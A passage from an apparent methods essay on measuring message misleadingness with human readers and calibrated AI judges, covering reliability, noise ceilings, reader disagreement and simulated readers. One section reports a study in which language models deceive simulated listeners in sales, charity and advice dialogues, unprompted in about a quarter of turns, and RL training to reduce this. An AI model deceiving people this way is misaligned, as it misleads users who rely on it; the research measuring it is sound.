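The number of readers needed depends on why people give different answers about the same message. Some of the variation is chance, and its effect on the average shrinks as more readers take part. But a message can also fool one group of people and not another, and adding readers won't remove that difference. A single misleadingness score doesn't distinguish between these two sources of variation.

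### Where the variation comes from

One reader's error about one message is the sum of several parts:

error = overall average + message + reader + reader-by-message + residual

The *message* term is what the experiment is after: "halves the risk" produces more error than "reduces the risk", averaged over everyone. The *reader* term covers people who overestimate the benefit of everything. The *reader-by-message* term covers reactions to one message in particular, as when someone whose mother had a stroke takes the stroke advertisement to heart but reads one for bananas coolly. The *residual* is whatever would change if the same person answered again, such as a slip of the slider. Statisticians call the variance of each term a *variance component*. (The message term also includes how hard the question is, which the comparison group then subtracts.)

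*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) estimated similar components for 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators labelled whether one sentence followed from the other, and two months later judged the pooled labels and explanations. Departures from the consensus label varied most between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on a log-odds scale), less between annotators (0.30) and least between rounds (0.22). Four people are too few to estimate how much people in general differ, but the result fits the idea that errors have a structure.

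Separating the components requires repeated measurements. If each reader sees one message and answers once, the spread of answers within a group combines the last three terms. Showing each reader many messages isolates the reader term. Isolating the residual requires asking the same person about the same message twice, which is awkward in a belief experiment because people remember their first answer.

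### Reliability and the noise ceiling

Call the score that an unlimited number of readers would give a message its true score, *T*. A real experiment gives *Y* = *T* + *E*, where *E* is sampling error. *Reliability* is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from real differences between messages:

reliability = var(*T*) / (var(*T*) + var(*E*))

Suppose readers' errors have a standard deviation of 0.30 within each group, and true scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 across messages. Each message has its own comparison group, and each group has *n* readers. A score is the difference between two averages, so var(*E*) = 2 × 0.30²/*n* = 0.18/*n*. The variance of the true scores is 0.01, so reliability is *n*/(*n* + 18). With 25 readers per group, reliability is about 0.58. With 100, it is about 0.85.

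The *noise ceiling* is the highest correlation with the measured scores that a perfect judge could expect. Such a judge would output *T* exactly. Since *E* is unrelated to *T*, the covariance of *T* and *Y* is just var(*T*), so their correlation is

var(*T*) / (sd(*T*) × sd(*Y*)) = sd(*T*) / sd(*Y*) = √reliability

In the example, the ceiling is about 0.76 with 25 readers per group and 0.92 with 100. A judge that correlates at 0.70 with the measured scores is therefore close to the ceiling in the smaller experiment and well short of it in the larger one. A judge's correlation can also exceed the ceiling by chance in a particular set of messages.

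If the experiment were repeated with new readers, the new scores would correlate with the originals at 0.58, the reliability, because both sets contain noise. A perfect judge would reach 0.76, so an AI judge can predict an experiment better than a second, identical experiment does. If the judge's scores vary from run to run, the most it can reach is lower. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks of Image Authenticity* (2026) approximates this limit as √(human reliability × model reliability). A judge with a reliability of 0.9 would then be expected to reach at most 0.72 against the 25-reader scores.

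Reliability also depends on which messages are in the set. The table shows the reliability if the researcher tests only advertisements for similar drugs, whose true scores vary half as much.

| Readers per group | Reliability, true SD 0.10 | Ceiling | Reliability, true SD 0.05 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| 25 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
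| 400 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

If the spread of true scores is halved, the experiment needs four times as many readers to be equally reliable. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) gives a real example from ratings of speech recordings. An automatic rater's correlation with listeners was 0.87 over the whole set, where the ceiling was 0.95, but only 0.39 on recordings with bursts of distortion, where the ceiling was 0.70. Noisy ratings explain some of the drop, but the automatic rater was also worse on those recordings.

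Researchers don't know *T*, so they estimate reliability from the data. Cumlin's method subtracts the average squared standard error from the variance of the measured scores and treats the remainder as real variance. If the measured scores have a variance of 0.0172 and the average squared standard error is 0.0072, the real variance is 0.0100 and reliability is again 0.58. The method allows some messages' scores to be noisier than others, as they will be if some messages divide their readers. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items, with three or more ratings each.

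The other common method is to split the readers at random into halves, score every message separately for each half, and correlate the two sets of scores. Each half has only half the readers, so the correlation *r* understates the reliability of the full experiment, and the Spearman-Brown formula corrects it to 2*r*/(1 + *r*). In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), which used people's ratings of how safe images looked, *r* was 0.36 and the corrected reliability was 0.53. The estimated ceiling rose from 0.37 with one rating per image to 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty.

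The two halves of the readers must not overlap. Cumlin tested a shortcut that reuses some of the same ratings on both sides of the correlation. On one set of speech ratings, the shortcut gave a correlation of 0.72, while two separate halves of the raters correlated at 0.30. In a misleadingness experiment, each message's comparison group needs splitting too. Subtracting the same comparison average from both halves gives them a shared error, which makes them appear to agree more than they should.

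Experiments on belief need many more people than direct ratings do, because subtracting one group's average from another's doubles the noise, and the effect of a message is often small compared with the differences between people. In *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of semantics, a single person's rating had a reliability of 0.25 to 0.40, and the average of eight people's ratings 0.72 to 0.84. In the stroke example, eight readers per group would give a reliability of only 0.31. But reliability is not evidence that a score measures the right thing. Direct ratings will be very reliable if the readers all share a prejudice against drug companies, and a leading question can consistently produce the same error.

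*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) also reports a lower benchmark, the correlation between one typical rater and the average of the others. A model that reaches it matches that average as well as a typical rater does. Misleadingness scores have no exact equivalent, because each reader sees either the message or the comparison, so one reader's answers can't show the message's effect.

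### More readers or more messages

Suppose a researcher can afford 5,000 readers who each see one message. They could test 100 messages with two groups of 25 readers each, or 25 messages with two groups of 100. The larger groups halve the standard error of each score, from 0.08 to 0.04, so they are better for deciding whether a particular advertisement misleads people.

The smaller groups are slightly better for evaluating an AI judge. If the judge's scores correlate at 0.8 with the true ones, the standard error of the estimated correlation, after correcting for the ceiling, is about 0.08 with 100 messages and 0.10 with 25. Each message's score is noisier with fewer readers, but there are more scores and their errors partly cancel out. More messages also cover more ways of misleading. But each additional message takes more work, because somebody has to choose a proposition, defend a warranted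 belief and perhaps write a correction.

Research on rating AI outputs faces the same trade-off between more items and more ratings per item, and its answers seem to conflict. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated comparisons between a model that answered as people do and a slightly worse one. On every dataset, at least one measure could distinguish the two with 1,000 ratings or fewer in total, but this almost always took more than ten ratings per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that tests using average error needed at least 25 raters per item, even with 1,000 items.

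*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) attributes much of the conflict to the studies' different aims. Adding items is generally better for checking whether a model matches the majority's verdict, while adding raters is better for checking whether it captures the range of opinion. None of these figures carries over directly to misleadingness, where most of the variation in scores would be due to chance with ten readers per group.

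### Comparison groups that messages share

Giving every message its own comparison group is wasteful when many messages concern the same proposition. A researcher testing 100 versions of the stroke advertisement could compare them all with one group that saw an unrelated advertisement. But if that group happens to be unusually knowledgeable, and its average error is 0.06 lower than it should be, all 100 scores will be 0.06 too high.

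The errors in the scores are now correlated. If every group has 25 readers, each score's error variance is 0.0036 from its own readers plus 0.0036 from the shared group, so the errors of any two scores correlate at 0.5. The shared error doesn't affect the ranking, because it shifts every score equally, but it does affect the average of the 100 scores. Treating the errors as independent would give that average a standard error of about 0.008 from sampling readers, when the real figure is 0.06. A judge fitted to these scores could therefore rank advertisements well but score all of them too high or too low by the same amount.

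A larger shared comparison group reduces the error common to all the scores. For *k* messages and a fixed total number of readers, the individual scores are most precise when the shared group is √*k* times as large as the group reading each message. For 100 messages with 25 readers each, that means 250 people in the comparison group. The experiment then needs 2,750 readers, compared with 5,000 for separate comparison groups, and the common error has a standard deviation of 0.02.

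Errors are also correlated when the same people read many messages, because one gullible participant raises the score of every message they read. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured how much ignoring this changes the results in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They ran simulations based on 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people had rated for safety, and compared a model that matched the raters with a deliberately worsened one. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the simulation ignored who had given which rating, and 0.045 when it kept track. On social media comments rated in batches of 20, keeping track of batches raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result from 500 to 2,500 on several measures. Anyone calculating standard errors for misleadingness scores should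 therefore resample whole readers, with all their answers, as well as messages.

### Disagreement that is not noise

Imagine two more advertisements for the stroke drug. Without seeing either, every reader gives the false proposition a probability of 0.20. One advertisement calls the drug's benefit "substantial" and raises every reader's belief to 0.35. The other has a bar chart with a truncated axis. Four-fifths of readers check the axis and stay at 0.20, while the rest go by the height of the bars and end up at 0.95. The average belief is 0.35 in both cases, so both advertisements score 0.15.

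The "substantial" advertisement shifted every reader's belief slightly, and perhaps nobody will act on it. The chart convinced one reader in five of something badly wrong. Beliefs among readers who saw the chart have a standard deviation of 0.30, the same figure that counted as noise in the earlier calculation. The average is equally precise whether that spread comes from wandering attention or from a real division between readers, but understanding what the message does depends on knowing which it is.

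Researchers who collect labels for training AI systems usually take a majority vote and discard the rest, and they have argued for years about what this conceals. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) asked crowds to identify the relation between two terms in medical sentences. One sentence stated that DDT controlled the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were in short supply. Annotators split on whether it expressed that antibiotics treat typhus, which a thoughtful reader can infer but a quick reader doesn't see. They didn't split over a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment, so the disagreement was information about the first sentence.

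Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, gave the name *human label variation* to plausible variation between people who are doing their best, as distinct from errors such as lapses of attention. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people chose between AI responses. People disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those cases looked like pure error.

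The best evidence that such disagreement can be reproducible comes from Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*. They had about 50 people per item rate on a slider how likely one sentence was to be true given another. After removing unreliable workers, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 answers each. For each pair, they set ten answers aside and fitted the rest both with a single bell curve, which assumes one true answer plus noise, and with a mixture that could have several peaks. For 20% of the pairs, the mixture had a substantial second component, and where the two fits differed, the mixture usually predicted the held-out answers better. In one of the divided pairs, the answer depended on whether "swatting" something has to be forceful. Two curves can also fit better than one when answers pile up at the end of the slider, so some of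 these pairs may not have two camps. But inattention alone should widen the spread without producing a second peak that recurs in new answers.

More context doesn't necessarily make readers agree more. When Pavlick and Kwiatkowski gave people single words, whole sentences or a full paragraph, the variance of the answers rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Longer texts are more tiring, which may explain some of the increase, and the measure of separate peaks did not rise significantly between sentences and paragraphs. Still, a researcher can't assume that adding the two risks to the stroke advertisement will make everyone read it alike.

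Stricter instructions reduce disagreement, but Aroyo and Welty found that they didn't improve quality, because people chose answers they didn't believe. Such instructions would do more damage in a misleadingness experiment, because they could remove the effect being studied. For example, telling readers that "halves" describes a relative change would make their answers agree more by preventing the misreading that the experiment was meant to measure.

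### Why readers react differently

Prior belief is the simplest reason. Suppose the stroke advertisement brings everyone to 0.70, but without it one group would be at 0.60 and another at 0.05. Compared with no message, the advertisement scores 0.10 for the first group and 0.65 for the second. The first group appears barely misled, although it ends up just as wrong as the second. Comparing the advertisement with a corrected version can avoid this problem, as it did for the Carlton advertisement.

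Expertise also changes what people take from a text, so an expert's reaction is a poor guide to the public's. Aroyo and Welty's medical experts were more likely than lay readers to find relations that a sentence didn't express, because they knew the relations to be true. For example, a sentence about the first physician to identify "the relationship between" haemophilia and a joint disease doesn't state that one causes the other. The experts still marked it as causal, while the crowd read it more literally.

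Political differences can cancel out completely. If a headline about a contested policy increases the error of one party's supporters by 0.20 and reduces the other's by 0.20, and the parties are equally large, its score is zero. Such differences need testing because they don't always appear where people expect them. Allen, Watts and Rand, for example, found no significant variation by party in the effect of vaccine misinformation. Testing is also demanding, because measuring a difference between two equal halves of the readers as precisely as the overall effect takes four times as many readers. In the stroke example, with 100 readers per group, the standard error is 0.04 for the overall score but 0.08 for the difference between halves.

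A message may have two legitimate readings. "Cuts the risk of stroke by 0.1%" can mean a fall of 0.1 percentage points, from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. It can also mean a fall of 0.1% of the existing risk, which would spare one person in 500,000. A reader who chooses the second reading is wrong about the drug, even though the wording allows it. The score should count that error, because the warranted belief is about the drug, not the sentence. Aroyo and Welty go too far for this purpose when they call truth outside mathematics "entirely relative". People can reasonably disagree about what an advertisement conveys even when there is no doubt about how many strokes the drug prevents.

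Readers disagree even about what would make "this drug is highly effective" true, because they set different standards for "highly". Chew and colleagues allow for such cases by giving each annotator an individual truth. When they redefined an error as rejecting one's own earlier answer, the standard deviation between items fell to almost nothing (0.05) and that between annotators rose to 1.19, so how often people made errors depended mainly on the person. A score based on individual truths would measure whether a message moved readers away from their own considered view. That may be useful, but it is a different quantity from the one defined here.

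The spread of answers alone rarely shows how much of the variation is legitimate and how much is noise, and *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) avoids assuming that it is all one or the other. A researcher can learn more by asking readers what they took the message to claim. If readers who answered 0.95 say the bars showed a huge benefit and those who answered 0.20 mention the axis, the division reflects a real difference in how they read the chart.

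### Whose average counts

When readers differ, the average depends on who is in it. Suppose the original stroke advertisement scores 0.00 among health professionals, 0.20 among other adults who are comfortable with percentages, and 0.50 among those who aren't. The score for any audience is the average of these figures, weighted by each group's share of the audience.

| Reference population | Professionals | Comfortable with percentages | Not comfortable | Score |
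|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 1% | 49% | 50% | 0.35 |
| Readers of a medical journal | 90% | 8% | 2% | 0.03 |
| Readers of a magazine for over-70s | 1% | 29% | 70% | 0.41 |
| "Reasonable readers", if they must understand percentages | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.20 |
| Most vulnerable group | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.50 |

Scores for different messages are comparable only if they refer to the same readers. The general public is a reasonable choice because a message online can reach almost anyone. But the score may then describe people the message never reaches. An article for neurologists, for example, could score badly because lay readers misunderstand a term that every neurologist knows.

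Scoring a message on its actual audience is the right choice for estimating its real-world effect, since multiplying the score by the number of readers gives the total error the message causes. This also reveals when an advertiser shows a dubious claim only to the people most likely to believe it. But audiences change whenever someone shares a post, and platforms know far more about them than outside researchers do. The same words would also get a different score in each place they appeared, which makes it awkward to judge the wording.

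A standard based on reasonable readers is fairer to writers, who can't foresee every misreading. It suits decisions about blame, and American regulators use a version of it. But somebody has to decide who is reasonable. Requiring readers to understand percentages lowers the score from 0.35 to 0.20 by leaving out half the public, many of whom are potential customers of the drug company. The definition of "reasonable" must also not depend on how people answer the belief question, because if being misled counts as unreasonable, no message can mislead a reasonable reader.

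The argument for judging a message by its effect on the most vulnerable readers is that harm is often concentrated among them. A fraudulent investment offer that fools only one person in 100 can still ruin that person, though its average score would be close to zero. But applying this standard to everything would condemn most ordinary writing, since nearly any sentence confuses someone. Researchers can also easily find a seemingly vulnerable group by chance. If they divide 100 readers per group into ten equal subgroups, each subgroup's score has a standard error of about 0.13. Even if the message affects all ten equally, the highest of the ten scores will exceed the true one by about 0.21 on average. Researchers should therefore name the vulnerable group in advance and recruit enough of its members.

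For a judge meant to score all kinds of messages, the general public is the most sensible default audience, provided that the researcher publishes subgroup scores alongside the average so that anyone with a different audience can reweight them, as in the table. For a decision about one message, it is usually better to use the message's actual audience and separately check any group that a mistake would hurt badly.

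### Alternatives to the mean

Different summaries of the same answers can rank messages differently. The next table compares the "substantial" advertisement, which raised every reader's error from 0.20 to 0.35, with the chart that raised the error to 0.95 for a fifth of readers.

| Measure | "Substantial" | Chart |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in mean error | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Increase in median error | 0.15 | 0 |
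| Increase in the 90th percentile of error | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Increase in share with an error above 0.3 | 100 points | 20 points |
| Increase in share with an error above 0.5 | 0 points | 20 points |

The median shows none of the chart's effect, so it is a poor choice for detecting harm to a minority. The 90th percentile shows the effect, but would miss a message that badly misled only one reader in twenty. A legal test based on a "significant minority" requires the share of readers beyond a threshold, but the order of the two advertisements on that measure reverses when the threshold moves from 0.3 to 0.5.

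The mean error is the area under a curve that shows, for each threshold from 0 to 1, the share of readers whose error exceeds it. For the "substantial" advertisement, the curve stays at 100% up to 0.35 and then drops to zero. For the chart, it drops from 100% to 20% at 0.20, then stays at 20% until it drops to zero at 0.95. Both areas are 0.35. Publishing this curve for the message and its comparison group therefore provides both the mean error and the share misled at every threshold.

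Subgroup means help explain a division between readers only if the researcher recorded the characteristic that divides them. If a chart fools people who never learned to read an axis, splitting readers by age or party may reveal little. The full distribution of responses would still show two clusters, but not which readers belong to each.

Estimating the distribution of answers to a single message takes more readers than the 15 or so per sentence in Aroyo and Welty's medical task. The overall pattern of answers settled at about that number, but they judged this on totals over a set of sentences. If a single message misleads a fifth of its readers, a group of 15 would contain three misled readers on average, and the estimated share would have a standard error of 10 percentage points. With 100 readers, the standard error would be 4 points.

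Plank urges researchers to publish every individual answer, with whatever background information they can responsibly release. For misleadingness experiments, that would mean publishing each reader's belief, assigned group and relevant characteristics, such as age and comfort with percentages. Others could then calculate the score for a different audience without rerunning the experiment, as long as the original sample included enough people like that audience.

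## Getting a score from the AI and fitting it to the reader scale

A researcher who has reader scores for a set of messages can give the same messages to an AI judge and check whether its answers correlate with those scores. The researcher first has to choose what to ask the model. Its raw answers will seldom be on the readers' scale, so the researcher then fits a curve that converts them into expected effects on belief.

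### Four ways to question the model

The table gives a sample prompt for each approach.

| Approach | Sample prompt |
|---|---|
| Rating | "An advertisement says that a drug halves the risk of stroke. The risk falls from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. How misleading is the advertisement, from 0 to 100?" |
| Forecast | "A hundred American adults read an advertisement saying that a drug halves the risk of stroke. They then estimated the chance, from 0 to 100, that at least 1 in 100 people who take it avoid a stroke because of it. What was their average answer?" |
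| Simulated reader | "You are a 67-year-old retired bus driver. You have just read an advertisement saying that a drug halves the risk of stroke. What is the chance, from 0 to 100, that at least 1 in 100 people who take it avoid a stroke because of it?" |
| Stated conclusions | "An advertisement says that a drug halves the risk of stroke. The risk falls from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. What does the advertisement encourage readers to conclude about the benefit, and what does the evidence warrant? How far apart are the two, from 0 to 100?" |

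Asking the model for a rating takes one call per message and no belief question. This relies on the model using "misleading" to mean an effect on readers' beliefs. The judge in *FACTWASH* evidently didn't, because it passed notes whose core facts were intact. A rating may also reflect how disreputable a message sounds.

A forecast is in the same units as readers' answers. To estimate the advertisement's effect, the researcher runs the prompt again for people who did not see it and subtracts one forecast from the other. This assumes that the model can accurately estimate what the audience believes beforehand and how the message changes those beliefs. When readers' beliefs can fall on both sides of the warranted belief, the researcher should ask for the average size of their errors rather than their average answer.

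With simulated readers, the researcher runs the prompt for many invented people, with and without the advertisement, and subtracts one average answer from the other. The answers can be wrong as long as the advertisement changes them as it would change people's. If simulated readers overestimate a drug's benefit by the same amount in both conditions, the subtraction removes the error. Unlike a human, the same simulated person can also answer under both conditions without the first affecting the second, because each call to the model starts afresh.

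It is easiest to see why a score is high when the AI states both the encouraged and the warranted conclusion, because a person can check them. But this approach assumes that the message encourages one main conclusion and that readers draw it. In Yi's dataset, the encouraged and warranted interpretations matched closely for all but one of the messages labelled non-misleading. The labels therefore follow the definition, but this isn't evidence that readers reach those interpretations.

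The gap between the two conclusions also doesn't account for what readers already believed. Carlton's list of rival cigarettes encouraged a belief that nearly everyone already held, so the gap would be wide even though the advertisement changed hardly anyone's mind. These scores are therefore closer to comparing a message with a corrected version than to comparing it with no message.

### When the model knows too much

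A judge needs to know the two risks to recognise that "halves the risk of stroke" is misleading, but it has to set them aside to predict what readers will conclude. People also struggle to set aside what they know, a difficulty psychologists call the *curse of knowledge*.

Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, tested models on 480 scenes in which the prompt contains something a character cannot perceive. Each scene had a second version in which only the hidden fact differed, so Zhang could subtract the effect of guessing. Across 11 open-weight models, characters used the content of speech they couldn't understand 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain, and the content of speech they couldn't hear 72 points more often. Most of the models could correctly state what the character perceived, but the hidden content still affected what the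 character said.

Five of six proprietary models rarely made this mistake, but this depended partly on the format of the prompt. Changing the layout of the scene and the description of the character together raised the rate in two of them from near zero to 13 and 21 points. Letting models reason first rarely helped, but giving them only what the character observes prevented the mistake.

The researcher should therefore leave the two risks out of a prompt for a simulated reader and compare the answer with the warranted belief afterwards. The researcher can also split the prompt for stated conclusions into two calls, asking in one what the advertisement encourages people to conclude, without supplying the evidence, and in the other what the evidence warrants.

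A model still has what it learned in training, even when the prompt leaves facts out. "Halves the risk" is a common example of a misleading statistic, and a model trained on many warnings about it may answer as a careful statistician would, or may overcorrect and predict that every reader will be misled. If the prompt uses an invented drug, the model can't recall the trial result, but it can still recognise the misleading wording. The only way to tell which way its predictions are wrong is to compare them with data from readers.

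### A simulated listener

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, used simulated listeners to score conversations. They had pairs of language models act out four tasks: a seller persuading a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advising a patient, a charity worker asking for a donation, and two players dividing up books, hats and balls. The speaker knew things that the listener didn't, such as whether the house had a garage. After each of the speaker's messages, a language model estimated what the listener now believed about each fact. The researchers' measure, *belief misalignment*, is

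*R* = (‖φ − *b*ₙ‖ − ‖φ − *b*₀‖) / *n*

Here φ is the list of facts, each 1 if true and 0 if false. The listener's beliefs are *b*₀ before the conversation and *b*ₙ after the speaker's *n* messages. The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. With one fact and one message, *R* is the misleadingness score relative to no message, so the stroke advertisement would get (0.55 − 0.20)/1 = 0.35. With several facts, *R* is zero if the listener learns one truth and one falsehood. Because *R* is divided by *n*, the same final error counts for less in a longer conversation.

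In one of the paper's examples, a buyer starts out wrong about two of five facts and an honest seller corrects both. The calculation uses three updates, so *R* = (0 − 2)/3 = −0.67. An earlier measure, *deceptive regret*, adds up belief changes in any direction, so it gives the same seller a score of 2, near the top of its usual range.

Abdulhai and colleagues recruited 20 annotators to rate 60 of the dialogues, 15 from each task, on a scale from 1 (least deceptive) to 5 (most deceptive), and then correlated these ratings with five automatic measures.

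| Measure | What the language model estimates | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Deception rating | How deceptive each statement is, from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |
| Falsehood count | Whether each statement is deliberately false | 0.609 |
| Deception count | Whether each statement is meant to deceive | 0.672 |
| Deceptive regret | How far the listener's beliefs moved | 0.738 |
| Belief misalignment | How much further from the truth they moved | 0.788 |

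The human data here are direct ratings, and nobody asked human listeners what they believed about the house after hearing the seller. The 0.788 therefore shows that belief misalignment agrees with what people regard as deceptive, but not that the simulated listener's beliefs match those a person would form. The prompts for the deception rating and the deception count also refer to whether the speaker *intends* to deceive. A prompt about the likely effect on a listener might have worked better.

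Sixty dialogues are too few to rank all five measures. If the dialogues are independent, belief misalignment's correlation of 0.788 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.67 to 0.87. Because every measure used the same dialogues, comparing them also depends on how strongly they correlate with each other. If belief misalignment and deceptive regret correlate at 0.8, the gap between their scores (0.788 and 0.738) is about one standard error, and an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 450 dialogues. The gap between belief misalignment and the deception rating (0.788 and 0.584) is more than two standard errors, so the data support ranking belief misalignment higher.

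The paper's examples also raise doubts about the simulated listeners. In a dialogue meant to show deception by omission, a charity worker talks about a planned community kitchen in Kenya and never mentions that the charity hasn't yet helped 100 children. The dialogue's belief misalignment score is 0.25, which the researchers attribute to the omission. But the simulated donor believed from the start that the charity had helped 100 children, and kept believing it. The whole score comes from the last update, when the donor wrongly concludes that the charity has high administrative costs and stops believing in the kitchen, even though almost the entire conversation is about it.

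In another example, a patient begins with correct beliefs about five ways to boost energy. The nutritionist's first message is only about protein, yet the patient's recorded beliefs change to match exactly the methods the patient prefers. The language model apparently recorded the patient's preferences as beliefs. These examples are only illustrations, and such errors may average out over thousands of dialogues. Still, the total can look plausible even when the individual changes in belief do not, so anyone using simulated readers should read a sample of the individual answers.

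The scale also needs care. Abdulhai and colleagues converted belief misalignment to a 0 to 1 scale and report an average of 0.419 for the house task. Raw scores on that task generally ran from −1 to 0.5. If the conversion was linear over that range, a conversation that left the buyer's total error unchanged would score 0.67, and an average of 0.419 would mean that buyers typically ended up better informed. The paper's headline figure, that models deceive in about 26% of dialogue turns without instructions to do so, matches the average of the deception count, not of belief misalignment.

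The researchers also used belief misalignment as a training signal. They trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the house task with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for keeping the simulated buyer's beliefs accurate. Its belief misalignment was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-following version, a reduction of 77.6%. Its success at the seller's task was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53. The same kind of simulated buyer supplied both the reward and the final score, so the result can't show whether human buyers would be less misled.

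### Predicted and measured effects

A better test of simulated readers is to compare them with effects measured in people. In a 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues did this for 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. They had GPT-4 answer as a range of Americans would under each condition, then took the difference between the average answers as the predicted effect. The predicted effects correlated with the measured ones at 0.85 and were at least as accurate as forecasts by people.

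The published version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (*Nature*, 2026), uses a slightly different archive of 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model can't simply have memorised the results. But the predictions systematically overestimated effect sizes, by about a factor of two according to a commentary on the paper by the economist Steve Bickley. He also reports that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

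A high correlation across 70 different experiments comes partly from telling a strong manipulation on one topic from a weak one on another. A misleadingness judge often has to rank similar messages, such as two wordings of the same advertisement. The *Nature* paper's second archive is closer to that task, with 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are experiments that test many interventions at once. The correlations there were lower, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

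Other tests also found that models predict the direction of effects better than their size. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) reran 154 psychological experiments with GPT-4 as the participant. GPT-4 replicated 76% of the 618 main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where an effect depends on another factor. Only about 19% of GPT-4's confidence intervals contained the original effect size. Where the original study had found no effect, GPT-4 produced a significant one 71.6% of the time. An AI judge with this fault would report that harmless advertisements mislead people. The low replication rate for interactions is also a reason not to rely on simulated readers for scores by subgroup.

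Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, predicted the outcomes of 276 economic experiments in real-world settings with 78% accuracy, but were less accurate on subjects such as ethnicity and social norms. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, simulated three experiments on foreign-policy decisions with GPT-4o. They correctly classified the effect in all three experiments on individuals and got its direction right in five of six comparisons on groups.

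Checking whether simulated readers' answers resemble people's can be misleading, because a model can predict individual answers well and still misjudge a message's effect. Li and Ji (2026) found this in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*. They simulated 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment with 11 messages about climate change. Three small models predicted individual answers almost as well as ordinary regression did, with average errors of about 25 points on a 100-point scale compared with about 23. But the models' errors in estimating the messages' effects were about 9 points, compared with 4 for regression.

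Li and Ji then chose between prompts using only data from people who had seen no message, as a researcher without experimental results would have to. The models' answers were most realistic when the prompt included answers from similar respondents, but this prompt also increased the error in predicted effects in eight of nine cases. For one model's predictions of environmental action, that error rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. A prompt that had the model reason from values to beliefs to actions reduced the error in eight of nine cases, but didn't consistently make the answers more realistic. Researchers should therefore choose prompts for simulated readers by comparing predicted and measured misleadingness scores, rather than by how realistic the answers look.

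Simulated people also seem to be more consistent than real ones. In Li and Ji's human data, the correlation between belief in climate change and environmental action was 0.11. In one model's simulated answers, it was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 with the prompt about values. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, found that simulated responses to misinformation also overstated the link between believing a story and sharing it. If people are less predictable than their simulations, simulated readers will make a message's effect look more uniform than it is.

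Asking a model to predict an effect can give a very different number from simulating the effect. In *Automated Social Science* (2024), a model predicted the results of simulations in which the same type of model played the participants. Its predictions had the right sign in 10 of 12 cases but were on average 13.2 times too large, or 5.3 times with the worst one excluded. Forecasts and simulated readers therefore need separate fitting, though this comparison doesn't show which is closer to human behaviour, because its benchmark was a simulation.

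Most of these tests used GPT-4 or small, inexpensive models, and the best current models may estimate sizes better. New reader data would make this easy to check. Fitting can also remove a consistent overestimate.

### Fitting the judge's scores

The next table shows invented ratings and reader scores for six advertisements for the stroke drug, relative to no message. It also shows two fitted curves.

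| Advertisement | Judge's rating | Reader score | Straight line | Isotonic curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ask your doctor about preventing strokes" | 30 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| "Reduces the risk of stroke" | 40 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| "Worry less about strokes" | 50 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| "Substantially reduces the risk of stroke" | 60 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| "Halves the risk of stroke" | 70 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
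| "A miracle of modern medicine" | 80 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| **Average error** | **0.40** (rating ÷ 100) | | **0.05** | **0.02** |

Simply dividing the ratings by 100 gives scores that are wrong by 0.40 on average. The straight line that minimises the squared errors is

fitted score = −0.18 + 0.006 × rating

The −0.18 corrects the offset, because this judge scores even a harmless advertisement at 30, and the 0.006 corrects the scale. Together they reduce the average error to 0.05.

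A straight line assumes that ten extra points on the rating mean the same extra error everywhere on the scale. *Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher rating never means a lower effect. As *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains, it picks the curve with the smallest squared error among all those that never go down. To find this curve, the researcher sorts the messages by rating and works upwards, replacing any reader score that is lower than the one before, and the one before it, with their average. The merging continues until no score is lower than the one before. Here 0.08 and 0.06 become 0.07, and 0.35 and 0.25 become 0.30. The curve interpolates between the ratings in the table, so a rating of 65 becomes 0.225. Above 80 it stays at 0.30, whereas the straight line keeps rising.

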